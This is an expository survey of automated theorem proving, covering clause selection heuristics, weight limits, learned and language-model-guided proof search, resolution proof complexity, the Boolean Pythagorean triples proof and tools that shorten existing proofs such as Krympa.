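The finished proof shortens the goal, derives Blue(m(a)) and reaches the contradiction. It does not need the other two clauses stored in round 4. Real searches store far more unneeded clauses. Schulz and Möhrmann's *Performance of Clause Selection Heuristics for Saturation-Based Theorem Proving* reports that the waiting list grows roughly with the square of the number of used clauses, and that in their prover, E, it reaches about 30 million clauses after 300 seconds.

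### Selecting by weight and by age

Schulz and Möhrmann give two reasons for selecting light clauses first. Small clauses tend to be general, so they apply in many places, and the contradiction the prover is looking for is a clause with no symbols.

The drawback is that a heavy clause may wait a very long time to be selected, even if the proof needs it. In principle its turn does come, since only finitely many different clauses can go before it, but the wait may exceed any practical running time. Provers therefore also select some clauses by age. Kinyon describes the default cycle of Prover9, which has nine selections: the oldest clause, the four lightest "false" clauses and the four lightest "true" ones. Roughly, "false" clauses come from reasoning backwards from the negated goal and "true" ones from reasoning forwards from the axioms. A clause with 99 older ones is selected within 100 cycles,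 or 900 selections, whatever its weight.

In 2016, Schulz and Möhrmann tested how much these choices matter. They ran the prover E with 14 selection rules on 13,774 provable problems from TPTP, the standard library of test problems for such provers, and allowed 300 seconds per problem. The table shows five of the rules.

| Selection rule | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Oldest first | 35.8% |
| Lightest first | 38.8% |
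| All original clauses, then lightest first | 44.1% |
| Ten lightest for every oldest | 53.6% |
| An "evolved" mixture of five rankings | 61.2% |

Selecting the lightest clause first was only slightly better than selecting the oldest first, but mixing the two was much better than either. The ten-to-one mixture solved 7,385 problems. Lightest-first and oldest-first selection, run separately for 300 seconds each, solved 6,329 between them, so many proofs seem to need both kinds of selection within one search. The third row suggests that pure lightest-first selection is weak partly because heavy axioms wait too long. The exact ratio made little difference overall, as mixtures from two-to-one to fifteen-to-one all solved between 52% and 54% of the problems.

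Problems consisting only of single equations and inequations were an exception. Lightest-first selection solved 63% of them and oldest-first 32%. Raising the ratio from two-to-one to fifteen-to-one increased the success rate from 60% to 70%.

On other problems, provers do better when they select clauses more often by age than by weight. Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, searched automatically for good settings of Vampire on several problem sets. On problems exported from the proof assistant Isabelle, the best settings selected sixteen clauses by age for every one by weight, and on problems from the proof assistant Coq the ratio was four to one. How strongly a prover should favour short formulas therefore depends on the problems.

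### Rewriting and subsumption

A preference for simplicity also determines which form of a formula the prover keeps. In the example, the prover used m(m(x)) = x only from left to right, to make terms smaller. In general it needs a term ordering, a rule for deciding which of two terms is smaller that allows no infinite descending sequence. Each rewrite replaces a term with a smaller one, so rewriting always stops.

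A term that is smaller in the prover's ordering can still be longer. In the manual for its prover Saturate, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics advises users to choose an ordering in which smaller terms are closer to the standard form they want. This usually means ranking a defined symbol above the symbols used in its definition. With the definition double(x) = x + x, the prover then replaces double(x) (two symbols) with x + x (three symbols). The formula gets longer, but the prover no longer has to handle two ways of writing the same thing.

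Subsumption deletes a clause that a more general one covers. One clause covers another if substituting terms for the first clause's variables can turn it into all or part of the second. For instance, Blue(x) covers Blue(a), and Blue(m(a)) covers clause 4 in the example. The general clause normally has no more symbols than the one it covers.

A prover can favour short formulas without losing the ability to prove any theorem. A contradiction that follows from a specific clause also follows from a more general one, so the prover can discard the specific clause when it has both. The superposition calculus, the system of inference rules in Vampire's default strategy, remains complete although it uses a term ordering to rewrite terms and rule out many inferences. Selecting clauses by weight and age is also safe, because it only changes the order in which the prover considers them.

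### Weight limits

A weight limit discards every new clause above a certain weight. This keeps the waiting list small, but it can remove a clause that every available proof needs.

The earlier proof of x·y = y·x from four laws shows how this happens. The theorem has weight 7. Suppose the prover uses all four laws for rewriting, so that (x·y)·z always becomes x·(y·z). Apart from trivial equations, it can derive only two equations directly from the laws: x·(x·z) = z, of weight 7, and x·(y·(x·y)) = e, of weight 9. With a weight limit of 9, it keeps both, and two more equations of weight 7 complete the proof. With a limit of 8, it discards the weight-9 equation. The only other equation it can then derive has weight 11, so it discards that too, and the search ends without a proof.

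But the theorem has a proof in which no derived equation is heavier than 7, once terms such as e·z have been shortened to z. The associative law gives (x·y)·y = x. Combining this with x·(x·z) = z gives (x·y)·x = y, and multiplying both sides by x on the right gives x·y = y·x. The prover cannot find this proof because it rewrites (x·y)·y to x·(y·y), then to x·e and finally to x, which leaves only x = x. Without a weight limit, this rewriting is harmless because the prover can still reach the theorem through the heavier equation, which the limit rules out.

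If a search with a size limit ends without a proof, that does not show that the goal is false. For example, Kinyon found that Prover9 could no longer prove one algebra theorem once the limit was below 24. Prover9 never applies the limit to the original clauses, so it keeps heavy axioms but can discard heavy clauses derived from them.

Vampire's limited resource strategy adjusts the cut-off during the search. As Suda describes it, the prover estimates how fast it is processing clauses and removes those it would not reach at that rate in the time left. If it selects 1,000 clauses a second and has five seconds left, it will select only about 5,000 more. It can discard any clause further back in the queue, because new clauses can only push that clause back further. The prover loses only clauses it would never have reached if the estimate is right, but it may miss a proof if the search speeds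 up.

Many users accept this kind of risk because a complete method is of little use if it runs out of time. Chvalovský and colleagues used automatic search to build a set of five complementary strategies for Vampire. None of them used a complete rule for choosing which parts of a clause to combine with others.

### Light formulas and short proofs

A weight limit restricts the size of each formula but not the number of steps, so a low limit can rule out the shortest proof and leave a longer one. Of the two proofs compared earlier, one had six light clauses and the other had five, including one of weight 60. With a limit of 20, the prover can find only the six-clause proof.

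The weight of a proof's heaviest clause is an unreliable guide to the proof's length. When Kinyon lowered Prover9's limit on clause weight from 48 to 40, the heaviest clause in the new proof had weight 39, down from 41, but the number of steps rose from 192 to 216. Lowering the limit at other points in the same series of runs shortened the proof.

Selecting the oldest clause first comes closer to a preference for short proofs, and Schulz and Möhrmann say the motivation for it is to find the shortest proofs. This strategy works through the consequences roughly level by level, so it tends to find proofs whose longest chain of inferences is short. Such a proof can still have many steps if it has many branches.

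Subsumption can also lengthen a proof. If a general clause took ten steps to derive and the prover later derives a special case in two, it discards the special case. The finished proof then contains the ten-step derivation, even if the special case would have been enough. Such deletions are one reason the first proof a prover finds is rarely the shortest.

### Learned clause selection

Features of a clause other than its weight and age might also predict whether it belongs in a proof. In Suda's version of Vampire, a neural network scores every clause, and the prover always selects the clause with the best score. One part of the network processes the history of inferences behind a clause, which generalises its age. Another part processes the structure of the clause's terms, which generalises its weight. The network also receives twelve simple features, including age and weight.

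Suda trained the network on records of successful searches. At each selection, some of the waiting clauses later became part of the proof, and training raised their scores relative to the others. The improved network then guided new searches, which supplied more examples.

Suda trained the network on 15,000 TPTP problems and tested it on the remaining 4,477, with a limit of about ten seconds per problem. The best version solved 20% more of the test problems than Vampire's default strategy, which selects equally often by age and by weight. In the main experiment, the network used about a third of the available computation. But on test problems that both versions solved, the guided prover needed on average 5.5 times fewer selections, which more than offset the computation the network used.

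Suda also removed parts of the network to see what each contributed. Leaving out any one of the history, the term structure or the simple features made it perform only slightly worse, but with just one of the three it barely improved on the default strategy. Information about size is therefore useful, but the network needed to combine it with other information to do much better than the default.

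Chvalovský and colleagues tested whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of problem. They trained separate models on TPTP and on problems from the Mizar library, Isabelle and Coq. On 5,000 test problems from each of the last three sources, a model trained on the same source raised the number solved from 1,543 to 3,101 for Mizar, from 2,178 to 2,715 for Isabelle and from 399 to 772 for Coq. On problems from a different source, the trained models did worse than the default strategy. The only exception was the TPTP model on Mizar problems, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the Mizar problems that TPTP contains.

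The researchers suspect that the models mostly learned to cope with the way each source encodes its problems, though their study of individual cases has not yet found one main explanation. A single model trained on all four sources avoided most of the difficulty. It took 17 days to train and solved 95% to 101% as many problems as the specialised models. The simpler rule of counting symbols has the practical advantage that it needs no training and does not depend on a particular collection.

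Learned selection also adds less to a prover that already runs many strategies in turn. Chvalovský and colleagues spent 20 days searching for strategies with and without neural guidance and built schedules from them. Within about 12 seconds, a schedule using both kinds solved 76.1% of the TPTP problems, while one without guidance solved 67.8%. When both schedules had time to finish, the combined one solved only 4.1% more problems.

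In another experiment, the same researchers switched off Vampire's term ordering, which lets the prover make many more inferences. Without guidance, the success rate on TPTP was 40.4%, compared with 55.3% for the default strategy. A trained model raised it to 61.3%, so good selection can make up for losing a restriction that normally keeps the search manageable. Keeping the ordering still worked better, since the default strategy reached 70.3% with its own trained model.

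One reason to remove the term ordering is that some theorems have short proofs without it and only long ones with it. This could have given the unrestricted version an advantage on hard problems. For much of the 20-day search, only that version had solved several of them, mostly in set theory, but a strategy with a term ordering eventually solved these too. Chvalovský and colleagues could not confirm on TPTP that the difference in proof length matters in practice.

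### Provers built on language models

Many provers built on language models work inside a proof assistant. The model reads the current goal and proposes tactics, which are commands that solve the goal or replace it with others. The proof assistant runs each tactic, and the search then has to decide which of the partial proofs to extend. Instead of weight, it often uses the probability that the model assigns to the tactics. *BFS-Prover* (2025) ranks a partial proof of L tactics, with probabilities p₁ to p_L, by

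score = (log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L^α,

where α is a setting between 0 and 1 and the highest score comes first.

With α = 0 and logarithms to base 2, the score is minus the number of bits needed to encode the tactics using the model's predictions. This number of bits is a description length, and every tactic that is not certain adds to it, so the search favours short proofs. With α = 1, the score is the average per tactic, so length no longer counts against a proof. Suppose one partial proof has two tactics of probability 1/4 each and another has five of probability 1/2 each. They take 4 and 5 bits, so the search ranks the shorter one first when α = 0. When α = 1, their scores are −2 and −1, so it ranks the longer one first.

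The designers of these provers have often tried to weaken the preference for short proofs. In *BFS-Prover*, raising α directs the search towards theorems that need a long chain of tactics. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses the same formula with α = 1 by default, to offset what it describes as an inherent bias against longer proofs.

Probability also differs from size, since a long tactic that is common in the training data can score higher than a short but unusual one. *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that in early experiments that predicted tactics and lemmas separately, the model overwhelmingly favoured a few tactics that occur in nearly every proof. Another way of averaging log-probabilities made almost no difference, and the paper concludes that the usual scoring function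 has significant shortcomings.

Some systems measure size directly. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) describes a prover for Isabelle that ranks partial proofs by the number of remaining goals and the length of the proof script.

A system can also learn to prefer short proofs during training. Google DeepMind (2024) used AlphaProof and a second program for geometry to reach silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by trial and error. According to the news article *DeepMind's latest*, training rewarded it for each statement it proved or disproved and penalised it for each reasoning step. A successful proof would therefore earn more if it had fewer steps.

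In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such a penalty in an open system inspired by AlphaProof. Every tactic costs one unit. A neural network estimates the remaining cost of each partial proof, and the search uses this estimate to favour shorter continuations. If a tactic splits a goal into several independent ones, the estimate is the cost of the hardest remaining goal, not the sum. The estimate is therefore closer to the length of the proof's longest chain, called its level, than to the proof's total length.

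Training shortened the model's proofs. On 151 problems the model solved at all three stages compared, the average proof fell from 21.7 steps before reinforcement learning to 11.2 after four rounds and 5.2 after the fifth. During the fifth round, the researchers began keeping at most the two lowest-cost proofs of each theorem for further training, but they did not test how much of the drop this caused. Switching off the cost estimates during search changed the final model's results only slightly. The average rose from 16.5 steps to 17.4 on problems solved both ways, and the total number solved fell from 195 to 193 out of 244.

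The steps became longer as their number fell. Between the first and last stages, the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66, and the median time Lean needed to run one rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds. Multiplying the average number of steps by the median length gives about 410 characters per proof before training and 340 after. This rough estimate suggests that the text of the proofs shrank far less than the number of steps, which fell about fourfold. Wang and colleagues think the model got better at finding useful intermediate results, but they also saw it increasingly pack several operations into one tactic, which lowers the number of steps without reducing the computation. They suggest that future systems could also count running time or the length of the tactics.

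Even without such training, a proof with few steps can involve a great deal of work. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (2025) compares two Lean proofs of a problem from a 1984 mathematics competition. In one, a single call to Lean's simplifier replaces more than 2,000 lines of the other. The simplifier works mainly by rewriting, so the computer carries out the steps that the shorter proof omits.

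## When the shortest proof is long or cannot be found

A size limit helps a search only if a small solution exists and the search can find it. Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, has exact results about both conditions. Many of them concern resolution, a proof system for propositional logic, in which every variable is true or false. Most SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula true, are based on resolution. *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019) notes that these solvers routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, yet some formulas with only a few hundred are too hard for all of them.

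### Length and width

A propositional clause joins literals with "or", and each literal is a variable or its negation. A formula here is a set of clauses that must all be true. Resolution has one rule, which infers "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x", where A and B stand for any other literals. A refutation shows that a formula is contradictory by deriving the empty clause, which has no literals and so cannot be true.

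For example, the clauses "x or y", "not x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or not y" cannot all be true. Three lines refute them:

1. y, from "x or y" and "not x or y"
2. not y, from "x or not y" and "not x or not y"
3. the empty clause, from lines 1 and 2

The length of a refutation is the number of clauses in it, usually counting the original clauses, so the length here is seven. The width is the number of literals in the widest clause, which here is two.

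Every contradictory formula with n variables has a refutation of at most 2^(n+1) − 1 clauses, which rules out all 2^n assignments one by one. With 100 variables this limit is about 2.5 × 10^30 clauses, so a refutation is useful only if it is far shorter.

### Short refutations and narrow clauses

Ben-Sasson and Wigderson, in *Short proofs are narrow*, proved that a formula with a short refutation also has a narrow one. Suppose that a formula has n variables, that its clauses have at most k literals, and that it has a refutation of length S. Then it has a refutation of width at most

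k + c · √(n · log S),

where c is a constant that does not depend on the formula.

The proof fixes a threshold d and removes the wide clauses, those with more than d literals. There are only 2n literals, so some literal occurs in at least a fraction d/(2n) of the wide clauses. Making that literal true satisfies these clauses, which removes them from the refutation. After about (2n/d) · log S such choices, no wide clauses are left. The remaining refutation applies only to the formula with those variables fixed, and restoring each variable adds at most one literal to the width. Setting d to about √(n · log S) balances d against the number of restored variables.

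The theorem justifies a simple search. The program derives every clause it can of width at most w, starting with a small w, and raises w by one whenever it can derive no new clauses. There are fewer than (3n)^w clauses of width w or less, so the search takes time n^(O(w)), meaning n to the power of some constant times w. If a short proof exists, the search is therefore guaranteed to be smaller, even though the program is not given the proof or its length.

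The guarantee is weak, however. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, at most three literals per clause and a refutation of length 1,000. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the theorem guarantees a refutation of width 34 or less. But there are about 1.3 × 10^37 clauses of width 34 or less and only 1.3 × 10^30 assignments, so trying every assignment would take less work than deriving all those clauses. With a million variables and a refutation of a million clauses, the bound gives about 2^46,000 clauses, which is fewer than the 2^1,000,000 assignments, but either search would be infeasible. The search may succeed at a much smaller width than the theorem guarantees.

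The bound is much better for tree-like refutations, in which each use of a derived clause requires a separate derivation. For these, Ben-Sasson and Wigderson proved that the width is at most k + log₂ S. If the refutation of length 1,000 is tree-like, the width is at most 12, and there are about 4.6 × 10^18 clauses to consider.

For general refutations, the square root cannot be improved by much. Buss and Nordström describe a family of formulas that deny that every finite ordered set has a smallest element. For a set of m elements, the formula has on the order of m² variables and a refutation of length on the order of m³. But Bonet and Galesi showed that every refutation has width at least on the order of m, the square root of the number of variables.

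A narrow refutation can also be far longer than the short one that guarantees it. Thapen (2016), in *A Tradeoff Between Length and Width in Resolution*, constructed formulas about nodes arranged in levels. Each node has an arrow to a node on the level below, and may have any of m colours. The formula makes three claims:

- The first node on the top level has no colour.
- Each node has all the colours of the node its arrow points to.
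- Every node on the bottom level has a colour.

These cannot all be true, because the arrows lead from the first node to a bottom node, whose colour must carry back up to the first. The short refutation works upwards from the bottom, showing at each level that every node has a colour. A clause stating that a node has a colour must list all m possibilities, so it has width m. A narrower refutation follows one path at a time, but it needs a different clause for every possible path. Thapen proved that every refutation of width less than m is exponentially long. A width limit can therefore exclude every short proof, as weight limits in theorem provers can.

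### Theorems with no short resolution proof

The pigeonhole principle states that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes if no two share a hole. People prove it by counting. Its negation, written in clauses, has a variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. One clause per pigeon states that it is in some hole, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons states that the two are not both in that hole. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, this gives 110 variables and 561 clauses.

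Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest resolution proofs of this principle. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, state that these proofs need at least 2^(δn) steps, for some constant δ > 0 and all sufficiently large n. They present a later proof by Pavel Pudlák, which turns a refutation into a game.

A defendant claims that the pigeons fit, and a prosecutor asks him questions such as "Is pigeon 3 in hole 5?" The prosecutor wins when the answers on his record contradict each other openly. He can delete answers from the record, and he follows an instruction book with one page for every record that can arise. Any refutation, read backwards from the empty clause, gives such a book with at most two pages per clause. A short refutation would therefore give a short book, and Pudlák shows that every winning book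 is long:

1. The defendant secretly puts n/4 random pigeons into random holes and gives answers that fit this arrangement. He assigns a hole to another pigeon only once the record rules out half the holes for it.
2. Before he can be caught, the record must contain a lot of information about at least n/4 pigeons. For each of them, it gives the pigeon's hole or rules out at least half the holes.
3. On average, n/16 of those pigeons are among the ones he placed at random. Each of these has less than a two-thirds chance of agreeing with the record, so any particular record of this kind has an exponentially small chance of fitting the whole arrangement.
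4. Every game passes through such a record, so the book must contain exponentially many of them.

Random formulas can pose the same difficulty as the pigeonhole formulas. According to Buss and Nordström, formulas made of random three-literal clauses, with enough clauses to make them contradictory, almost always require refutations exponential in the size of the formula.

The pigeonhole principle has short proofs in stronger systems. Extended resolution adds a rule for defining new variables, and Haken notes that it gives proofs of polynomial length. The proof removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. A new variable is true when pigeon i is in hole j after a rearrangement. This happens if pigeon i was already in hole j, or if it was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole j. If n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes, the rearrangement fits n pigeons into n − 1 holes. Repeating this step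 eventually puts two pigeons into one hole, a contradiction.

Definitions therefore reduce the proof length here from exponential to polynomial. Without them, even a perfect search strategy would fail for large n, because Haken's bound applies to every resolution refutation.

### Short proofs that are hard to find

A short refutation may exist and still be hard to find. A proof system is automatizable if some algorithm finds a proof in time polynomial in the size of the formula plus the length of its shortest proof. Atserias and Müller proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) that resolution is not automatizable unless P = NP. The condition cannot be weakened, because resolution is automatizable if P = NP.

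The proof gives an efficient way to turn any formula F, with at most three literals per clause, into another formula G. If F is satisfiable, G has a refutation of polynomial length. If F is contradictory, every refutation of G has a length exponential in a power of G's size, and that power can be close to a half. An algorithm that found refutations in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one could therefore decide whether F is satisfiable. It would run on G for as long as it needs when a short refutation exists, and F would be satisfiable exactly when it found a refutation in that time. This would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

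The formula G is a modified form of the claim "F has a resolution refutation of length s", for a suitable polynomial length s. If F is satisfiable, the claim is false, and a satisfying assignment gives a short refutation of the claim. Every line of a refutation of F would have to contain a literal that is true under this assignment. One can check this line by line and reach a contradiction at the last line, the empty clause, which has no literals.

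If F is contradictory, the claim that F has a refutation of length s is hard to refute. F has a refutation of length 2^(n+1), so the same claim with that length in place of s is true. Atserias and Müller show that narrow clauses cannot distinguish the two claims, so the claim about length s has no narrow refutation. They then modify the formula that encodes this claim so that the lower bound on width gives a lower bound on length.

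Finding refutations in subexponential time, a much weaker requirement than polynomial time, is also impossible unless every problem in NP has a subexponential algorithm. These are worst-case results, so they are compatible with the success of SAT solvers on many industrial problems. But they rule out any general guarantee that a search will be quick whenever a short proof exists.

A stronger system can make proofs shorter, but it does not avoid the difficulty of finding them. Extended Frege, for example, can match the short proofs of extended resolution. Atserias and Müller cite an earlier result by Krajíček and Pudlák that Extended Frege is not automatizable if the RSA encryption scheme is secure.

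### Gödel's speed-up theorem

New axioms can shorten proofs even more than definitions do. In 1936, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a system can be strengthened so that, for every computable function f, some theorem has a proof of length L in the stronger system, but its shortest proof in the weaker one is longer than f(L). This fails for some added axioms, such as those the weaker system can already prove easily. It holds if the stronger system can prove that the weaker one is consistent, meaning free of contradictions.

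The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and this sentence:

"This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols."

Take the sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. If the sentence had a proof that short, one could verify that proof within Peano arithmetic and so prove the sentence false as well, which would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

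The sentence also has a proof in Peano arithmetic, because one can list every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and check that none of them proves it. But any proof in Peano arithmetic has at least a googolplex symbols, as the sentence states. Adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom turns the argument in the previous paragraph into a short proof.

Adding an axiom differs from adding a lemma, which the old axioms already imply. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so anyone who uses the short proof has to accept an additional assumption. The example is artificial, and the theorem does not show which axiom would shorten a proof that mathematicians care about.

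### The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof

The only known proofs of some results outside logic are also enormous. A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a triple. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that they cannot. Such a division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

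A computer can check a valid division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. To show that none exists for 7,825, Heule and colleagues had to refute a formula. It has a variable for each number that occurs in a triple, which is true if the number is in one part and false if it is in the other. Two clauses per triple state that its members are neither all in the first part nor all in the second. The formula had 6,494 variables and 18,944 clauses, and they reduced it before solving it:

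1. They repeatedly removed any triple with a number that occurred in no other remaining triple, since that number can always be placed to suit it. This left 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses.
2. The two parts are interchangeable, so they put the number 2,520 in the first part without loss of generality.
3. A program split the problem into a million cases, each fixing the positions of between 12 and 49 numbers, and then split each case again.
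4. A SAT solver refuted every case and recorded its steps.

The purpose of splitting is to produce parts with short refutations, which the solver handles well. Heule and colleagues estimated that the program's default rule for choosing where to split would have needed a total of 300,000 hours of processor time. Tuning the rule for this problem reduced the total to 35,000 hours. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

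The recorded proof took up almost 200 terabytes, or about 200 megabytes per case. It is written in the DRAT format, as a list of clauses to add and delete. An added clause may rule out some solutions but not all of them. Checking every case took about 16,000 hours of processor time. A further check confirmed that the million cases covered all possibilities.

General compression programs, combined with special methods for clauses, reduced the proof only to 14 terabytes. Heule and colleagues therefore published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records only how the cases were split. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours and then check it. An even shorter description would consist of the encoding program, which is 19 lines of C, and the solving programs, which could in principle repeat the whole computation. The proof is therefore very long but has a short description,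 although recovering it from a shorter description takes more computation.

Researchers later rebuilt the proof and checked it again with a formally verified program. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that the rebuilt proof took up 175 terabytes, and 389 after conversion to a more detailed format for the checker. The conversion took 871 days of processor time, and the checking took 2,608. The result still depends on the propositional formula representing the problem correctly, and on trust in a proof that nobody can read.

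The last step of the argument is easy to follow. If 2,520 is in the first part, every valid division of the first 7,824 numbers also has 5,180 and 5,865 in the first part, and 625 and 7,800 in the second. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot go in either part. But nobody has a short explanation of why those four numbers must be where they are.

No one has shown that a short proof is impossible. DRAT is about as powerful as extended resolution, so a much shorter proof may exist even in DRAT. Heule and colleagues ask whether a proof that people could read exists or whether a huge case split is the best possible. They also conjecture that a similar limit exists for any number of parts. They write that this could conceivably be true but unprovable from the usual axioms of mathematics, because the proofs for each number of parts grow too fast.

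## Shortening a proof after it has been found

Unless P = NP, no method can always find a short proof quickly when one exists, at least for resolution. But a prover can first find a proof of any length, and a second program can then look for shorter proofs of the same theorem.

A program that shortens an existing proof can guess at changes, because a checker verifies every new version. If a shortened proof contains an error, the checker rejects it and the user keeps the old one. The statement of the theorem has to stay fixed, since otherwise the program could shorten the proof by proving something weaker. The program also starts with a list of formulas known to lead to the theorem, which the original search lacked.

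### Feeding a proof back as hints

Kinyon shortens proofs with hints, a technique that Robert Veroff developed for a different purpose: using the proof of an easy special case to guide the search for a proof of the general case. Suppose a theorem about distributive lattices is easier to prove for Boolean algebras, which are lattices with extra properties. The user first proves the theorem for Boolean algebras and puts the steps of that proof on a hint list. Then, in the harder search, the prover selects any new clause that is the same as a hint, or more general than one, as soon as possible. If several clauses qualify, Prover9 selects the lightest first.

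Kinyon instead gives Prover9 the steps of its own proof of the same theorem as hints. The hints change the order in which the given-clause loop selects clauses, which leads to different inferences. Clauses that the first search reached late may now combine early and allow a shorter proof. Kinyon calls a proof stable if Prover9 finds essentially the same proof again when given that proof's steps as hints. In his experience, the first proof is usually very unstable.

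His example concerns loops, which are like groups but need not be associative. The goal is the Moufang identity, ((x·y)·x)·z = x·(y·(x·z)), a weak form of associativity. Each run after the first used the steps of the previous proof as hints.

| Run | Weight limit | Proof length | Level | Heaviest clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | default | 470 | 43 | 87 |
| 2 | default | 265 | 42 | 49 |
| 3 | default | 236 | 39 | 49 |
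| 4 | 48 | 192 | 33 | 41 |
| 5 | 40 | 216 | 35 | 39 |
| 6 | 38 | 205 | 33 | 34 |
| 7 | 33 | 195 | 29 | 34 |
| 8 | 30 | 183 | 30 | 34 |

The second run needed 169 selections, compared with 935 in the first, so improving the proof took much less search than finding it. The third run improved the proof less, and the heaviest clause stayed at weight 49. Kinyon says that further runs would eventually have made the proof longer as often as shorter.

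He therefore lowered the weight limit to 48, just enough to exclude the heaviest clause, which had weight 49. By default, Prover9 exempts clauses that match a hint from the limit, so he also had to switch this off. Prover9 then had to find a proof without that clause, and the new proof was 44 steps shorter.

The next three proofs were all longer than 192 steps. Kinyon carried on from them anyway, knowing that he could return to the 192-step proof, and with a limit of 30 he reached 183. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected the runs that led there. (The heaviest clause stays at 34 in the last rows because two of the axioms have that weight, and the limit does not apply to axioms.)

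Prover9 found no proof with a limit below 24, so Kinyon left the limit at 24 and repeated the procedure until he had a proof of 150 steps. Its level, the length of its longest chain of inferences, was 40, up from 30 in run 8. He then made Prover9 select hints by age for one run and went back to the usual order. After a few more runs, he had another 150-step proof, of level 29.

Kinyon presents this as the simplest proof he found in a casual search, and there may well be a shorter one. His figures also leave out rewriting steps, which Prover9 doesn't count. He warns that a proof with a lower reported length sometimes contains many more rewrites, so part of a reduction may come only from replacing counted steps with uncounted ones.

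The whole procedure is easy to automate, although Kinyon carried it out by hand. Wos had worked in a similar way with OTTER, and *Automating the search for elegant proofs* describes his method as iterative and "clearly not an algorithm".

### Reproving a proof in pieces

A program can use hints to influence a new search for the whole proof, or it can take the old proof apart and look for a better proof of each piece. In *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*, Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026) present Krympa, a tool that takes the second approach for proofs about equations.

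The challenge came from the Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024 to find out which laws for a single binary operation imply which others. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that the participants did not trust the output of automated provers, and used the provers' records to rebuild the proofs in Lean. Vampire had proved that the first of these two laws implies the second:

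- Law 650: x = x·(y·((z·x)·y))
- Law 448: x = x·(y·(z·(x·z)))

The proof had 62 steps and was unintelligible, so Tao asked for another, produced by any means. Switching to Twee, a prover that specialises in equations, gave a proof of 137 steps.

Krympa works as follows:

1. It runs Vampire and turns the refutation into a direct proof. Where Vampire derived p ≠ q from r ≠ s, the direct proof derives r = s from p = q.
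2. It treats every line of the direct proof as a lemma and sets up three problems for each. One is to prove the lemma from the axioms alone, and another is to prove it from the axioms and all earlier lemmas. The third is to prove a more general version from the axioms, in which new variables replace expressions such as x·y.
3. It gives each problem to both Vampire and Twee and keeps the shortest proof of each lemma.
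4. It chooses two lemmas as stopping points, the second of them near the end of the original proof. It then looks for short proofs from the axioms to the first lemma, from there to the second, and from there to the theorem.
5. It repeats step 4 with other pairs of lemmas and returns the shortest complete proof.

Using only two stopping points keeps the number of combinations manageable. For Tao's problem, the result was a 20-step proof, with seven steps from Vampire and thirteen from Twee. Each step rewrites an expression using one equation. Krympa also writes the proof in Lean so that it can be checked.

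At least two people had already answered the challenge. Kinyon used Prover9 to find a 24-step proof of a stronger result, that law 650 implies x = x·y. This means that the operation always returns its left input, and law 448 is a special case. Bruno Le Floch wrote a proof by hand, loosely based on several Prover9 runs to which he had added intermediate results as assumptions or goals. His Lean version has only 14 rewriting steps, but it also contains other reasoning, and Kondylidou and colleagues judge it to be about as long as theirs overall.

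Krympa's proof also contains Kinyon's stronger result, although it never states it. Two of its lemmas hold for all x and w and for any element T of the form a·((b·a)·a):

- w·(T·w) = w
- x·(T·x) = (x·(T·x))·(w·(T·w))

The first lemma reduces the second to x = x·w. Krympa only had to prove law 448, so its proof substitutes y·(z·(x·z)) for w. The number of steps does not show the stronger result, x = x·w, which is probably the most useful thing to know about the theorem.

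Kondylidou and colleagues also tested Krympa on 1,431 problems from the same project. Most had short proofs to begin with, and the average fell from 6.6 steps to 4.5. On the 117 problems whose first proof had at least 15 steps, the results depended on which problems Krympa set up for each lemma:

| Problems set up for each lemma | Average proof length |
|---|---|
| Original Vampire proofs | 26.3 |
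| From the axioms alone, and generalised | 19.2 |
| From earlier lemmas, and generalised | 11.4 |
| From the axioms alone, and from earlier lemmas | 11.8 |
| All three | 11.8 |

Allowing the provers to use earlier lemmas made the largest difference. Setting up all three kinds of problem gave slightly worse results than leaving one out. Kondylidou and colleagues attribute this to the provers' time limits, which make results vary between runs, and to the different choices Krympa then makes when combining the pieces. The gap between 11.4 and 11.8 is therefore too small to mean much.

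The largest reduction was from 151 steps to 10. The shorter proof has three lemmas of one step each, followed by a chain of seven replacements. But that chain passes through an expression with 16 variable occurrences, while neither side of the equation it proves has more than four. Kondylidou and colleagues suggest that future versions could account for the size of expressions, an idea they credit to Le Floch.

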